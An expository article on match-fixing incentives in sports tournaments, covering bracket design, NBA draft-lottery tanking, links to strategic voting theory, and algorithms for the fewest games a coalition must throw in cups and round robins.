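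The figure of 25 per cent is only a rough guide to how often a team would want to lose. The simulation considers only the next opponent, although a team may care more about avoiding a favourite later in the bracket. It counts an opportunity that requires five extra goals the same as one that requires a single goal. It also leaves out teams that would tank before the other group had finished, and does not allow for teams that would never lose on purpose. Csató argues that the results are more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting, and in that comparison scheduling alone is a weak remedy.

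Bigger gains are possible when the reward for losing depends on which teams meet. In *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021), Csató simulated European qualifying for the 2022 World Cup, which also used results from the earlier Nations League. Keeping certain teams out of the same qualifying group cut the probability of a successful deliberate loss from more than 1.4 per cent to less than 0.013 per cent.

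### Drawing the bracket after the groups

A team cannot choose its next opponent by losing if nobody knows which opponent each finishing place will bring. Csató writes that every team wants to win its group game if a random draw decides its next opponent, and gives the Champions League as an example. That example is now out of date because UEFA replaced the group stage in 2024/25, as Devriesere and colleagues note.

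The old draw matched group winners with runners-up from other groups. Suppose there are eight groups, and in one of them a favourite has finished second behind a weak winner. A team in another group has a 30 per cent chance of beating the favourite, 60 per cent against the weak winner or any other runner-up, and 40 per cent against any other group winner. In a fixed bracket that pairs these two groups, the team has a 30 per cent chance of winning its next match if it finishes first and 60 per cent if it finishes second. With a draw among the seven other groups, this one surprising result is no longer enough to make second place better, because the chances are about 56 per cent from first place and 43 per cent from second.

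A draw still leaves some reasons to lose. If enough groups have surprise winners, the runners-up may be stronger than the winners on average, and finishing second is again better. Organisers could avoid this by ignoring group places in the draw, but then a team that had already qualified would gain nothing by winning its group. No draw prevents a team from losing to keep a dangerous rival from qualifying, as a did when it let b finish ahead of c.

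A team's place in its group can also affect more than which opponent it plays next. At a 1998 championship in Southeast Asia, Thailand and Indonesia had both already reached the semi-finals when they met. The group winner had to travel to another city to play the hosts, Vietnam, while the runner-up could stay and play Singapore. According to Csató, the Indonesian defender Mursyid Effendi deliberately scored an own goal. FIFA fined both teams and banned Effendi from international football for life. Drawing lots for the opponents would have removed the difference in travel only if the draw had also determined the venues.

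The main drawback of a late draw is the lack of notice. Schneider and colleagues recommend releasing brackets as late as possible when match-fixing is a concern, but they acknowledge that this inconveniences athletes and fans and could reduce ticket sales. They suggest it may be practical for sports such as Olympic taekwondo, where some events finish in a day at one venue. It would be much harder to do at a World Cup spread over many cities.

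A compromise is to draw lots within bands of similarly ranked teams. Hegarty and colleagues describe such a scheme by the mathematician Allen Schwenk. He had shown that the usual seeding can give the second-best player a better chance of winning a cup than the best player, even when the ranking is correct. His scheme keeps the top players apart in the early rounds and adds just enough randomness to prevent this. But it relies on the ranking reflecting the players' strength, and a group stage can produce a wrong ranking. Schwenk told Hegarty and colleagues that no major sports competition had adopted the scheme.

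### Letting teams choose their opponents

Organisers could let the teams with the best group results choose their opponents. If a favourite unexpectedly finished second in its group, the winner of another group could then choose a weaker opponent instead of having to play it, so finishing first would still be an advantage.

Even when group winners can choose their opponents, a team may be better off finishing second if the winners can choose only among runners-up and most of the strong teams have come second. Csató also mentions a more limited proposal, in which the winners of two neighbouring groups play each other if both say they prefer to. He reports that this can substantially reduce the temptation to lose at a World Cup, though one winner can still block the match.

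According to Csató, a full choice of opponents would either make the World Cup longer or require extra restrictions that make it less fair. It would also give an advantage to teams that play their last group games later, since they would know more about their possible opponents. He therefore thinks organisers are much more likely to accept changes to group labels and schedules, even though his own simulation shows that these achieve little.

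### The NBA draft

The National Basketball Association (NBA) rewards low finishes to keep the league balanced. Its teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, and a lottery that favours weaker teams decides who chooses first. This gives a team that can no longer reach the playoffs a reason to lose. The reward comes in later seasons, so monotone rules for deciding the current champion would not remove this incentive.

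In the 2025–26 season, the NBA fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 and the Indiana Pacers $100,000 for "overt tanking", according to Bellus (2026), in *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?* Bellus describes the level of tanking that season as unprecedented. Fines work best against teams that make their intentions obvious. A team can also weaken itself by resting players or giving young ones more playing time, and it may have honest reasons for doing either.

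The league then changed the odds, starting with the 2027 draft. Under the old lottery, the three worst teams each had a 14 per cent chance of the first pick. The fourth-worst team had a 12.5 per cent chance, the eighth-worst 6 per cent, and the best team that missed the playoffs 0.5 per cent. A team that slid from eighth-worst to fourth-worst more than doubled its chance.

The new lottery gives the best odds to seven of the ten teams that finish below the play-in, a short set of games for the last playoff places. The three worst teams have lower odds, and Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, calls their places the "Zone of Shame". The play-in teams that finish ninth and tenth in each of the league's two conferences get the same reduction.

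A team near the bottom that still owns its draft pick now has a reason to win games and climb out of the last three places. But a team in tenth place in its conference can improve its lottery odds by dropping to eleventh. Engelmann (2026), in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, calls eleventh the best place to finish in a conference. Because of this incentive, Ziller expects tanking to move up the standings to teams that could compete for a play-in place but choose not to.

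Those teams do have something to lose, because tenth place gives a team a chance of reaching the playoffs. But it must win two play-in games to get there, so if it has an even chance in each, it will succeed one time in four. A team that values its draft pick highly may decide that this chance isn't worth the lower odds of a high pick.

Other writers disagree about how many teams will think this way. Hoops Habit's *The Nets must exploit the NBA's recent draft lottery changes* (2026) argues that the reform may encourage the Brooklyn Nets to tank. Amico's *NBA's new lottery gives teams reason to compete* (2026) argues that it leaves teams few reasons to game the system. Both could be right, since a rule can discourage most teams from losing on purpose while giving a few a new reason to do it.

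The lottery removes the reward for losing completely only if a team's odds never improve as its record gets worse. Otherwise, a team just above the point in the standings where the odds improve can gain by losing. Equal odds for every team would meet this condition, but the league weights the lottery to help weak teams, and equal odds would help them much less.

On 1 December 2026, Engelmann wrote that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. That is encouraging, but the season was only about six weeks old, and few teams would have had to choose between the play-in and a better draft pick by then.

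## How throwing games differs from strategic voting

Russell and Walsh adapted their planning methods from research on elections. An election can compare candidates in pairs, as a competition does with teams, and a voter can misreport a preference much as a team can throw a game. But a team's power over the outcome differs from a voter's, and most of the differences make the coalition's calculation easier.

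### Elections run like competitions

Suppose three voters rank three candidates. The first ranks them a, b, c; the second b, c, a; and the third c, a, b. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These are the same circular results as in the three-team cup, even though every voter's ranking is consistent.

Sequential majority voting, or the cup rule, puts the candidates in a bracket and decides each pairing by majority vote. If a meets b first and c waits in the final, c wins the election, just as team c won the cup. Copeland scoring, which counts pairwise victories, corresponds to the round robin. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) score candidates by victories minus defeats, which gives the same ranking when there are no ties.

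Any tournament graph can come from an election. Adding two voters can make candidate i beat candidate j without affecting any other pair. One voter ranks i first, j second and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest first, in the reverse order, and then i and j. The two ballots cancel out for every pair except i and j, where i gains two votes. Repeating this for every pair of m candidates takes m(m − 1) voters, or 240 for 16 candidates. An election and a competition can therefore start from identical results, but they differ in how somebody can change those results.

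### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the three-voter election, the winner, c, is the first voter's last choice. If that voter moves b to the top of the ballot, b beats a, then beats c and wins. The voter gets their second choice instead of their last by lying about preferring a to b. Team a achieved the same result in the cup by losing to b.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that changing the voting rule cannot remove this temptation altogether. Their theorem covers rules that always pick one winner and under which any of at least three candidates could win. Under every such rule, a voter can do better by misreporting for some set of preferences, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter alone decides the result. The theorem doesn't establish that such situations are common or that a voter in one would notice. With only two candidates, no voter can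 gain by misreporting in a simple majority vote.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves a similar result for rules that produce a full ranking, as a league table does. With two voters and five candidates, for example, no rule can treat the voters alike, respect every preference they share and also leave neither a reason to lie.

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang describe three ways around the theorem in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* The first is to assume that voters' preferences follow a certain pattern, for example that candidates can be placed on a line from left to right and every voter prefers those closest to their own position. Some voting rules give such voters no reason to lie, but an organiser cannot be sure that real voters fit the assumption. The second is to pick a ballot at random and elect its first choice. This also removes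 any reason to lie, but a candidate with very little support can win. The third is to accept that useful lies exist and hope that voters cannot find them.

### The hope that the calculation is too hard

Bartholdi and colleagues proposed this third approach. A voter can rank ten candidates in about 3.6 million ways and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion, so trying every ballot soon becomes impractical. If there were no much faster way to find a ballot that helps the voter, an election could be open to manipulation in principle but safe in practice.

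For many common rules, however, they found a fast way for a single voter who knows all the other ballots to find a ballot that makes the favourite win. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each next place with any candidate who can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. If nobody fits, no ballot can make the favourite win. The method works under Copeland scoring because moving a candidate down a ballot never raises that candidate's score.

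The method fails under the tie-break that Bartholdi and colleagues call second-order Copeland, which gives a tie for first place to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Chess federations used this tie-break or close variants at the time. Under this rule, ranking one candidate higher can help a rival who has beaten that candidate, so the voter can no longer fill the places one by one. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the voter's problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check.

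The proof is about whether the remaining games in the last round of a chess round robin can turn out so that player c wins. Several rivals have finished their games level with c but three points behind on the tie-break, and each has beaten three players who still have a game left. If all three of those players win, the rival catches c, so at least one of them must lose for c to win. But these players face one another in the remaining games, so a result that stops one rival may help another. Finding results that stop every rival is as hard as a standard logic problem.

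The problem is one of throwing games if every player due to win a remaining game is willing to lose it. Russell and Walsh's fast method for round robins counts a team tied for first place as a winner. The chess proof shows why this method cannot simply be extended to every tie-break.

*AI's War on Manipulation: Are We Winning?* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) reviews more than two decades of work on computational difficulty as a protection for elections. Computational difficulty does not protect fixed cups or round robins scored by wins.

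### The voters are the candidates

The number of candidates and the number of voters in an election can vary independently, and much of the research concerns elections with a few candidates and many voters. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that a coalition's manipulation problem under Copeland scoring can be NP-complete with only four candidates if some votes carry more weight than others, as shareholders' votes do.

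In this construction, the other voters have already settled every pairing except the one between a and b, where they are evenly divided. The coalition's favourite wins only if a and b tie, so the coalition must give exactly half its total weight to a and half to b. Weights of 3, 5, 8 and 10 can be split this way, since 3 + 10 = 5 + 8, but no polynomial-time method is known for deciding whether an arbitrary list of weights can be split evenly.

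A competition has no separate electorate that could grow in this way. Four teams play six games in a single round robin, so even a coalition of all four has just 64 plans to check. The coalition's problem can become hard only if the number of teams grows.

### One result instead of one ballot

Suppose 551 voters prefer a to b and 450 prefer b to a. At least 51 of a's supporters must change their ballots to reverse the result. In a competition, team a can turn a win over b into a loss by itself.

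This makes the calculation shorter. Conitzer and colleagues gave a method for cup elections that works through the bracket, finding every candidate who could win each part. For m candidates and n voters, it takes O(m³n) time, meaning the number of steps grows at most in proportion to m³n. Russell and Walsh adapted the method to teams and gave a bound of O(m²).

The factor n disappears because a coalition of teams has no ballots to count. In an election, a coalition must add up the votes to see whether it can make one candidate beat another. In a competition, it looks up one arrow in the tournament graph and, if the arrow points the wrong way, checks whether the team due to win is in the coalition. With 128 entrants and 10,000 voters, reading every ballot for each of the 8,128 pairs takes about 81 million steps, while a coalition of teams needs about 8,000 look-ups.

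The bound falls from m³ to m² because the method compares each pair at most once, as Vu, Altman and Shoham had noticed. The same observation lowers the bound for elections to O(m²n), so dealing with teams instead of voters saves only a factor of n. Cup elections are also easy to manipulate, even when votes have different weights.

For round robins, a team's power to decide a game outright matters more. The even split in Conitzer and Sandholm's proof is hard to find because each voter contributes only part of a total. A game without draws has no total to balance, because the team due to win decides the result by either playing honestly or losing on purpose.

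### Only its own games, and only downward

A ballot affects every pair of candidates, but a team can affect only the games it plays. In a 16-team round robin, a coalition of three teams plays in 42 of the 120 games and cannot change the results of the other 78.

Even in its own games, a team can only lose on purpose, so the coalition can treat every game between two outsiders, and every game an outsider is due to win, as already played. Russell and Walsh use this to turn the round-robin question into the elimination problem, which is to decide whether a team can still finish first given the games already played and those remaining.

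In a fixed cup or a round robin scored by wins, a coalition gains nothing by recruiting the team it wants to win. Teams can manipulate results only by losing on purpose, and that team cannot help itself win by throwing its own games. A candidate who joins a coalition of voters, by contrast, adds a vote.

The restriction also changes what a coalition can do to a team it wants to stop. Voters can put a disliked candidate at the bottom of their ballots, which may turn some of that candidate's pairwise wins into losses. Conitzer and Sandholm use this in a simple method for destructive manipulation under Copeland scoring. For each rival, the coalition ranks the rival first and the disliked candidate last, then checks who wins. The method is fast even with weighted votes.

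A coalition of teams cannot lower an outsider's score in a round robin. Members who would lose to the outsider in fair play cannot choose to win, and members who would beat it would only raise its score by losing. The coalition can therefore only try to lift another team above the outsider. This attack is weaker but just as easy to plan, since the coalition can consider each of the outsider's rivals in turn and throw every game that helps that rival. Russell and Walsh proved that this takes polynomial time under any scoring model.

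### Independent throws and consistent ballots

A voter who ranks candidate a above b and b above c must also rank a above c, but if teams a, b and c are all in the coalition, a can lose to b, b to c, and c to a. A voter can rank five candidates in only 120 ways. The ten games among five teams can turn out in 1,024 ways, and a coalition of all five teams could produce any of them.

Throwing games is easy to plan even though teams have more possibilities than voters have, because each throw is a separate decision. A team can lose to one opponent without changing its result against another. A voter who raises one candidate to help it in a particular pairing may also have to raise it above other candidates.

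In a cup election, this constraint does not matter. Suppose one set of ballots makes p win the left half of the bracket, another makes h win the right half, and the coalition has enough votes to make p beat h. Conitzer and colleagues showed how to build a single set of ballots that does all three. Each member ranks everybody in p's half above everybody in h's half, and keeps the order within each half from the ballots that worked there. Candidates from different halves meet only in the final, so the combined ballots leave the earlier rounds unchanged and give p all the coalition's votes against h.

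The trick relies on the fact that most pairs never meet in the bracket. Under Copeland scoring every pair counts, and the voters' problem is harder. *Copeland Voting* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2008) studies elections in which a candidate gets one point for a pairwise win, none for a loss, and α points for a tie. It proves that manipulation by two voters with unweighted votes is NP-complete for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1 except ½. The problem is easy with a single manipulator.

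The value of α matters because manipulators often need to turn a victory into a tie. The winner then loses 1 − α points and the other candidate gains α. The manipulators may need ties in some pairings but not in others, and both of their ballots must still be consistent rankings.

A related problem, microbribery, does not require a voter's preferences to be consistent. A briber can change a voter's preference between any two candidates without affecting the rest of the ballot, much as a team can throw one game without affecting its others. Earlier work had found a polynomial-time method for solving this problem when α is 0 or 1. Faliszewski and colleagues explain that their own proofs essentially require two consistent voters to produce a set of these separate changes.

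This suggests that consistent rankings are part of what makes the voters' problem hard, but the comparison is imperfect because the 2008 hardness proof does not cover α = 0 or α = 1, the two values for which microbribery was known to be easy, and because a briber can alter any ballot. The chess example shows that a problem can be hard even when the decisions are independent. No player there has more than one game left, so the results are independent, but the tie-break still makes the problem NP-complete.

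### Where the reward comes from

A strategic voter gets a preferred winner by lying. In a single-stage cup or round robin, a team cannot gain the title by throwing a game, because both formats are monotone. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which allows voters to have any preferences among the candidates, because a team that cares only about its own title has much more limited preferences. If team a also cares whether b or c becomes champion, it has the same reason to throw a game as a strategic voter has to lie.

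Money can create such a preference. Suppose the three-team cup pays 100 to the champion and 20 to the losing finalist. In fair play, team c earns 100, team a earns 20 and team b earns nothing. If team a throws the first game, team b earns 100, team c earns 20 and team a earns nothing. Team b could pay team a any amount between 20 and 100 to lose, and both would be better off than in fair play.

Russell asks, but does not answer, whether organisers could design prizes so that every team expects to earn more by playing fairly while winning still pays. Even if such prizes exist, they could not account for every outside payment, such as the gamblers' money in the 1919 World Series.

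The planning methods assume that the members are willing to take part and don't check whether any of them would gain. A coalition that would accept any of several champions can test each one. Conitzer and colleagues point out that for voters this multiplies the work by at most the number of candidates. In a fixed cup, separate tests are unnecessary because a single pass of the method finds every possible champion. The members can then choose the champion whose victory is worth most to them and negotiate how to share the gains.

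### Choosing winners from among the voters

In some elections the voters are also the candidates, as when a committee chooses its own chair. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) study how to select k members of a group using the members' votes for one another. They assume that each member cares only about being selected. Members therefore have no preferences among the others, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is not an obstacle. They want a rule under which nobody can improve their own chance of selection by changing their votes, and those selected still have a large share of the support.

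Without randomness, no such rule can guarantee any share at all, even if it selects everybody except one. A group of three that must select two of its members shows why. Suppose nobody votes. The rule leaves somebody out, say z, and selects x and y. The remaining cases follow from this:

- If only x votes, and votes for z, the rule must select z, the one member with any support. It must still select x, whose own vote cannot affect x's selection. That leaves y out.
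- If only y votes, and votes for z, the same reasoning leaves x out.
- If x and y both vote for z, then y must stay out, because the only change from the first case is y's own vote. By comparison with the second case, x must stay out too. Only z remains, but the rule has to select two.

Randomness helps when selecting one winner. Alon and colleagues divide the members into two groups at random, toss a coin to pick one group, and choose the member of that group with the most votes from the other group. The only votes that count come from members who cannot win. The most popular member is in the chosen group half the time, and on average half of that member's supporters are in the other group. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular member.

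Alon and colleagues proved that no rule of this kind can guarantee more than half when selecting one winner, and conjectured that half was achievable. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) also gives half as the limit, and looks for better results by giving the rule a prediction of the most suitable members.

These gains largely disappear if a rule must also prevent collusion, meaning that no two members can both benefit by changing their votes together. Such a rule can do hardly any better than picking winners at random. Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz studied the corresponding problem in competitions, where two teams fix the game between them.

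The two settings differ mainly in what a selfish participant wants to do. When a group chooses one of its own members by counting votes, members can improve their own chances by withholding votes from strong rivals, even those they think deserve to win. In a round robin, a team denies a rival a point by beating it, which is also what fair play requires. A good selection rule must therefore prevent members' votes from affecting their own chances, whereas a competition would be pointless if teams' results did not affect their own chances.

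Caring about others also has opposite effects in voting and in cups. Alon and colleagues consider members who benefit when somebody they support is selected. If they benefit at least as much from this as from being selected themselves, nobody has a reason to lie when the organiser chooses the members with the most votes. In a cup, a team that cares that much about another team's success may have a reason to lose to it.

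## Finding the fewest games to throw in a cup

The two halves of a fixed bracket share no teams, so games in one half cannot affect results in the other before the final. The same is true of the two quarters within each half, and so on down to single teams. A coalition that knows the tournament graph can therefore work out what it can achieve in each small part of the bracket and combine the parts, without listing every complete plan. The parts would no longer be independent if the cup reseeded teams between rounds or gave them a second chance after a defeat.

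### Which teams could win each game

For every game in the bracket, Russell and Walsh find the set of teams that could win it if the coalition threw the right games. Before the first round, each place in the bracket has one possible winner, the team seeded there. For any later game, let L and R be the sets of possible winners from the two parts of the bracket that lead to it. A team i in L could win the game if R contains at least one team j for which either of these is true:

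- i beats j in fair play.
- j beats i in fair play, but j belongs to the coalition and can throw the game.

The same test applies to each team in R against the teams in L. At the final, the set contains every team the coalition could make champion, including the one that would win if no games were thrown.

The test comes from Conitzer and colleagues, who had to merge the ballots from the two halves of an election. Thrown games don't need to be merged, because the two parts of the bracket involve different teams and games. If the coalition has one plan that brings i through its part and another that brings j through the other part, it can carry out both. The test also finds every possible winner of the game, since any such team must have won its own part and then beaten a team that won the other part.

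A coalition member can throw only one game in a cup, because the defeat eliminates it. The method does not have to enforce this limit separately, since a team that reaches a game has won all its earlier ones and so cannot have thrown any of them. Russell describes a plan for a cup as a choice, for each member, of the round in which it throws a game. Members who are not needed play honestly. Since each cheating team throws exactly one game, a plan with the fewest thrown games also needs the fewest teams to cheat.

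### Counting the throws

To find the cheapest plan, the coalition records a number beside each possible winner. Let cost(i, ℓ) be the fewest games it must throw for team i to get through the first ℓ rounds. No games have taken place at level 0, so cost(i, 0) = 0 for every team. For later rounds,

cost(i, ℓ) = cost(i, ℓ − 1) + min over j of [cost(j, ℓ − 1) + t(i, j)]

Here j runs over the opponents that i could meet in round ℓ and can get past. The term t(i, j) is 0 if i beats j fairly and 1 if j has to throw the game. If there are no such opponents, i cannot win the round, and the minimum number of thrown games is undefined.

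The formula adds the throws needed to bring i to the game, the throws needed to bring j there, and one more if j must throw the game to i. It counts the throws for j because i may be unable to get past the opponent that would arrive in fair play. The coalition may then do best to throw games in the other part of the bracket to provide a different opponent. For the same reason, the calculation has to keep the whole set of possible winners for each game. The chosen team may need an opponent that takes more throws to bring there than others in the set.

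To learn which games to throw, and not just how many, the coalition also records the opponent j that gave the minimum for each entry. It can then start with the chosen team in the final, look up that team's opponent and how each of the two reached the final, and continue back to the first round.

### Why no cheaper plan exists

Russell and Walsh prove by induction that the formula gives the true minimum. It is correct at level 0 because no team has played yet, so no throws are needed. They then assume it is correct for every team at level ℓ − 1 and consider a team i that could win its game in round ℓ.

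A plan with the stated number of throws exists. Let j be the opponent that gives the minimum. By assumption, the coalition can bring i to the game with cost(i, ℓ − 1) throws and j with cost(j, ℓ − 1), and the two plans do not interfere with each other. If j then has to lose on purpose, that adds one throw, so the total matches the formula.

No plan can use fewer throws than the formula gives. In any plan where i wins the game, i must get through its own part of the bracket, which takes at least cost(i, ℓ − 1) throws. Some team k comes through the other part, which takes at least cost(k, ℓ − 1). If i cannot beat k fairly, k must throw the game. So the plan uses at least cost(i, ℓ − 1) + cost(k, ℓ − 1) + t(i, k) throws. The formula takes the smallest such total over all opponents, including k, so its answer cannot exceed the number of throws in this plan.

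### Why the calculation is fast

Counting the throws does not raise the O(m²) bound. Two teams can meet at only one place in the bracket, so the method still compares each pair at most once, and the only extra work is adding up the throws and remembering the lowest total. Vu, Altman and Shoham (2009) counted pairs in the same way in *On the Complexity of Schedule Control Problems for Knockout Tournaments* to show that anyone who knows the probability of each result can also calculate a team's chance of winning a cup in O(m²) time.

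Most of the comparisons are in the late rounds, where each team has many possible opponents. In a cup with 128 teams, the first round has only 64 pairs to compare. The two semi-finals together have up to 2,048, and the final has up to 4,096, about half the total of 8,128.

### An eight-team example

Suppose eight teams play a cup. In the first half of the bracket, A plays B and C plays D. In the second half, E plays F and G plays H. In fair play:

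- A beats B, C and G.
- D beats A, C and G.
- E beats everybody except G.
- H beats G.

The coalition is D and H. If everybody plays honestly, A, D, E and H win their first games, D and E win the semi-finals, and E beats D in the final.

In the first round, A beats B and E beats F. Neither A nor E belongs to the coalition, so these results are fixed. D would beat C but can throw the game, so D can win with no thrown games and C with one. Likewise, H would beat G but can throw the game, so H can win with no thrown games and G with one.

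In the first half's semi-final, A plays either C or D. D beats A fairly, so D can reach the final without any thrown games. C cannot reach the final, because A beats C and will not throw the game. A needs one thrown game to reach the final, and there are two ways this can happen. D can throw its game to C, whom A then beats fairly, or D can beat C fairly and then throw the semi-final to A.

In the other semi-final, E plays either G or H. E beats H fairly, so E can reach the final without any thrown games. H cannot beat E, so it cannot reach the final. G beats E fairly, so G still needs only the one throw that got it through the first round.

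The final is therefore between A or D from the first half and E or G from the second:

- E beats D, and both arrive at no cost, so E's cost is 0.
- D cannot get past E but beats G. Bringing G to the final costs 1, so D's cost is 1.
- A cannot get past E either, but it beats G. Bringing A to the final costs 1 and bringing G costs another 1, so A's cost is 2.
- G cannot get past A. It can win against D, who arrives at no cost, if D throws the final. G has already cost 1, so its total is 2.

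The table gives the fewest throws each team needs to win each round. A dash means the coalition cannot make the team win that round.

| Team | First round | Semi-final | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | – | – | – |
| C | 1 | – | – |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | – | – | – |
| G | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 0 | – | – |

This calculation compared only 12 of the 28 pairs of teams. B and F lose to honest opponents in the first round, so how they would do against other teams does not matter. A coalition planning this cup could skip scouting the other 16 pairs, such as B against G or D against F.

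The example is small enough to check by going through every plan. H can throw only its first game, because it loses its second to E anyway. D can throw the game to C, the semi-final to A, or a final against G. The coalition therefore has seven possible plans, with these champions:

| What D does | If H plays honestly | If H throws to G |
|---|---|---|
| Plays honestly throughout | E, no throws | D, one throw |
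| Throws to C in the first round | E, one throw | A, two throws |
| Throws to A in the semi-final | E, one throw | A, two throws |
| Throws to G in the final | Not possible, as D would play E | G, two throws |

The fewest games that must be thrown for each team is the same here as in the calculation. A also has two plans that need equally few thrown games. H throws its game against G in both, but D loses to C in one and to A in the other.

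The formula treats these plans as equal because it assumes that A is certain to beat C. If the results were less certain, A would have a reason to prefer that D throw the semi-final. A would then reach the final whatever its own form, whereas it would still have to beat C if D threw to C.

### Losing to a third team

H never plays A in either of A's plans, but it helps A by losing to G on purpose. This puts G into the semi-final against E, the only team that A cannot beat in the final. G beats E fairly, and A can then beat G in the final.

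If D throws its game to C instead of to A, neither member of the coalition plays A. A beats B, C and G, and would have beaten all three in fair play. An investigator who reviewed only the champion's games would find nothing wrong, because both thrown games were first-round games between other teams.

The example in van Beek and Russell works the same way on a larger scale. In a 16-team cup, t9 would beat t1 in the final, but t13 and t16 want t1 to win. The only team in t9's half of the bracket that can beat it is t14, which would normally lose its first game. So t13 throws its first-round game to t14, and t16 does the same in the second round. t14 then beats t9 in the semi-final and loses to t1 in the final. Neither thrown game involves t1, and both teams try to win the game that t9 loses.

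### How many throws a plan can need

The champion of a cup meets one opponent from each of several separate groups of teams. A's first opponent must be B, its second is C or D, and its third is E, F, G or H. As Russell notes, the coalition can solve the problem for each group separately, because teams from different groups could meet only if one of them had already knocked out the chosen team. The fewest games the coalition must throw is the sum of the fewest for each round, which for A is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. In a cup with 128 players, the seven groups have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 players.

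This gives a quick lower limit on the number of throws. If the team that would win a group in fair play would beat the chosen team, the coalition needs at least one throw in that group's games or in the match between the two teams. A would lose to D in the semi-final and to E in the final, so the coalition needs at least two throws, and in this case two are enough.

The lower limit can be lower than the number of throws needed. In the 16-team cup that t13 and t16 rig for t1, t1 would lose only to t9, which suggests one throw might be enough, but it takes two to bring t14 through to eliminate t9.

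Russell also shows that if the coalition can make the chosen team win a cup with m teams, it never needs more than m/2 throws. The argument starts from the fact that, in a plan with the fewest throws, no team is thrown a game and then throws its next one. Suppose x throws a game to y, and y then throws its next game to z. If x had won the first game, it would have played z instead. Either z would beat x fairly and no throw would be needed, or x would throw that game and the coalition would use one throw instead of two.

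Suppose the coalition throws two games whose winners meet in the next round. Here w loses to x, y loses to z, and x then beats z. The game between x and z must be fair, since otherwise z would have thrown a game right after winning a thrown one. But y could have beaten z and played x instead. Then x would either beat y fairly or win because y threw the game, so the number of throws would not increase. By repeating this change wherever possible, the coalition arrives at a plan with the fewest possible throws and at most one thrown game in each such pair.

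A complete bracket for m players has m − 2 games before the final, which form (m − 2)/2 pairs. Allowing one throw in each pair and one in the final gives a limit of m/2 throws. For 128 players, the limit is 64 throws in 127 games, though a coalition that planned badly could throw all 127 if the chosen player would otherwise lose to everybody.

The plan with the fewest thrown games may use only part of the coalition. Russell gives another 16-team example, in which t1 would win in fair play and a coalition of six teams wants t7 to win. Only three of the six have to throw a game. In one such plan, t3 loses to t4 in the first round, and t5 loses to t7 and t13 loses to t15 in the second. t7 can then beat t4 in the semi-final and t15 in the final without further help.

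### Stopping a team from winning

A cup has exactly one champion, so stopping a team from winning means making some other team win. For this destructive version, the coalition runs the same calculation and picks whichever other team needs the fewest thrown games to win the cup. In the eight-team example, D needs one thrown game, while A and G need two each. Throwing one game is therefore enough to stop E. H throws its first game to G, G beats E in the semi-final, and D beats G in the final.

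If the coalition contained only H, it could still stop E in this way, and D would become champion without having agreed to anything. If it contained only D, it could not stop E, because H would beat G and then lose to E, leaving no team that could prevent E from winning.

The plan against E works because G can beat E in a fair game. A team outside the coalition will not lose on purpose, so to stop one that would otherwise win the title, the coalition has to find a team that beats it fairly and then throw enough games for the two to meet. A coalition cannot stop a favourite that would beat every other team in the cup unless the favourite is a member.

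A target that belongs to the coalition can throw one of its own games. The coalition therefore needs to throw exactly one game if the target would have won the cup in fair play, and none otherwise.

Stopping a favourite never takes more throws than making any one of its rivals champion, and it often takes far fewer. In Russell's example with six conspirators, making t7 champion takes three throws, but stopping t1 takes only one, by either t3 or t13. If t3 throws its first game to t4, then t4 beats t1, t5 and t9 fairly and wins the cup. Russell's diagram gives three throws for t4, but the accompanying table of results shows that one is enough.

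### Byes and prices

The bracket in these examples is complete, meaning that the number of teams is a power of two. Mattei, Goldsmith and Klapper (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bribery and Manipulation in Tournaments with Uncertain Information*, remove this restriction by filling the empty places with imaginary entrants that lose to everybody and cannot be bribed. A team with a bye then plays one of these entrants and is certain to win. The imaginary entrants less than double the size of the field, so the calculation still takes polynomial time.

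They also consider a model in which somebody outside the competition bribes teams to throw games and wants the cheapest way to give a team some chance of the title. Instead of counting as 1, each thrown game has a price that can depend on both the team that loses and the team it loses to. When results are certain, a team with some chance of the title is sure to win it. A coalition is a special case in which each member has a price of 1 and nobody else will throw a game at any price.

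Plans that use the same number of throws can differ in cost. Suppose D would charge 5 to lose to C in the first round but only 3 to lose to A in the semi-final, having by then won a game and perhaps some prize money. H charges 4 to lose to G, which both plans require. A's cheapest plan is then the one in which D loses to A, which costs 7. The plan in which D loses to C costs 9.

Back-to-back throws can also become worthwhile. Suppose x charges 10 to lose to z but only 2 to lose to y, and y charges 2 to lose to z. Having x lose to y and then y lose to z costs 4, while having x lose directly to z costs 10. The limit of m/2 throws therefore applies to plans with the fewest throws, but not necessarily to the cheapest plans. The formula still gives the right answer because it compares total costs and doesn't use that limit.

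A coalition that worries more about detection than money could replace each price with a score for how suspicious the defeat would look. A strong team's loss to a very weak opponent might score 5, and a loss in an even match 1. The coalition would then prefer several unremarkable defeats to one that everybody would notice. The calculation would take just as long, but the coalition would have to guess the scores.

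## Finding the fewest games to throw in a round robin

A team that loses on purpose in a round robin keeps playing, whereas in a cup it is eliminated, and its opponent keeps the extra win in the final table. Without draws, every game produces exactly one win, so throwing a game only moves a win from one team to another. A coalition that brings down the leader may therefore create a new one. To find the fewest games to throw, it has to work out which teams can take extra wins without overtaking the team it wants to win.

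### Thrown games as games still to play

Late in a season, fans face the elimination problem when they ask whether their team can still finish first or level for first.

A coalition that knows the tournament graph faces the same question before the competition starts. It treats games that an outsider would win as already played and games that a member would win as still to play, including games between two members.

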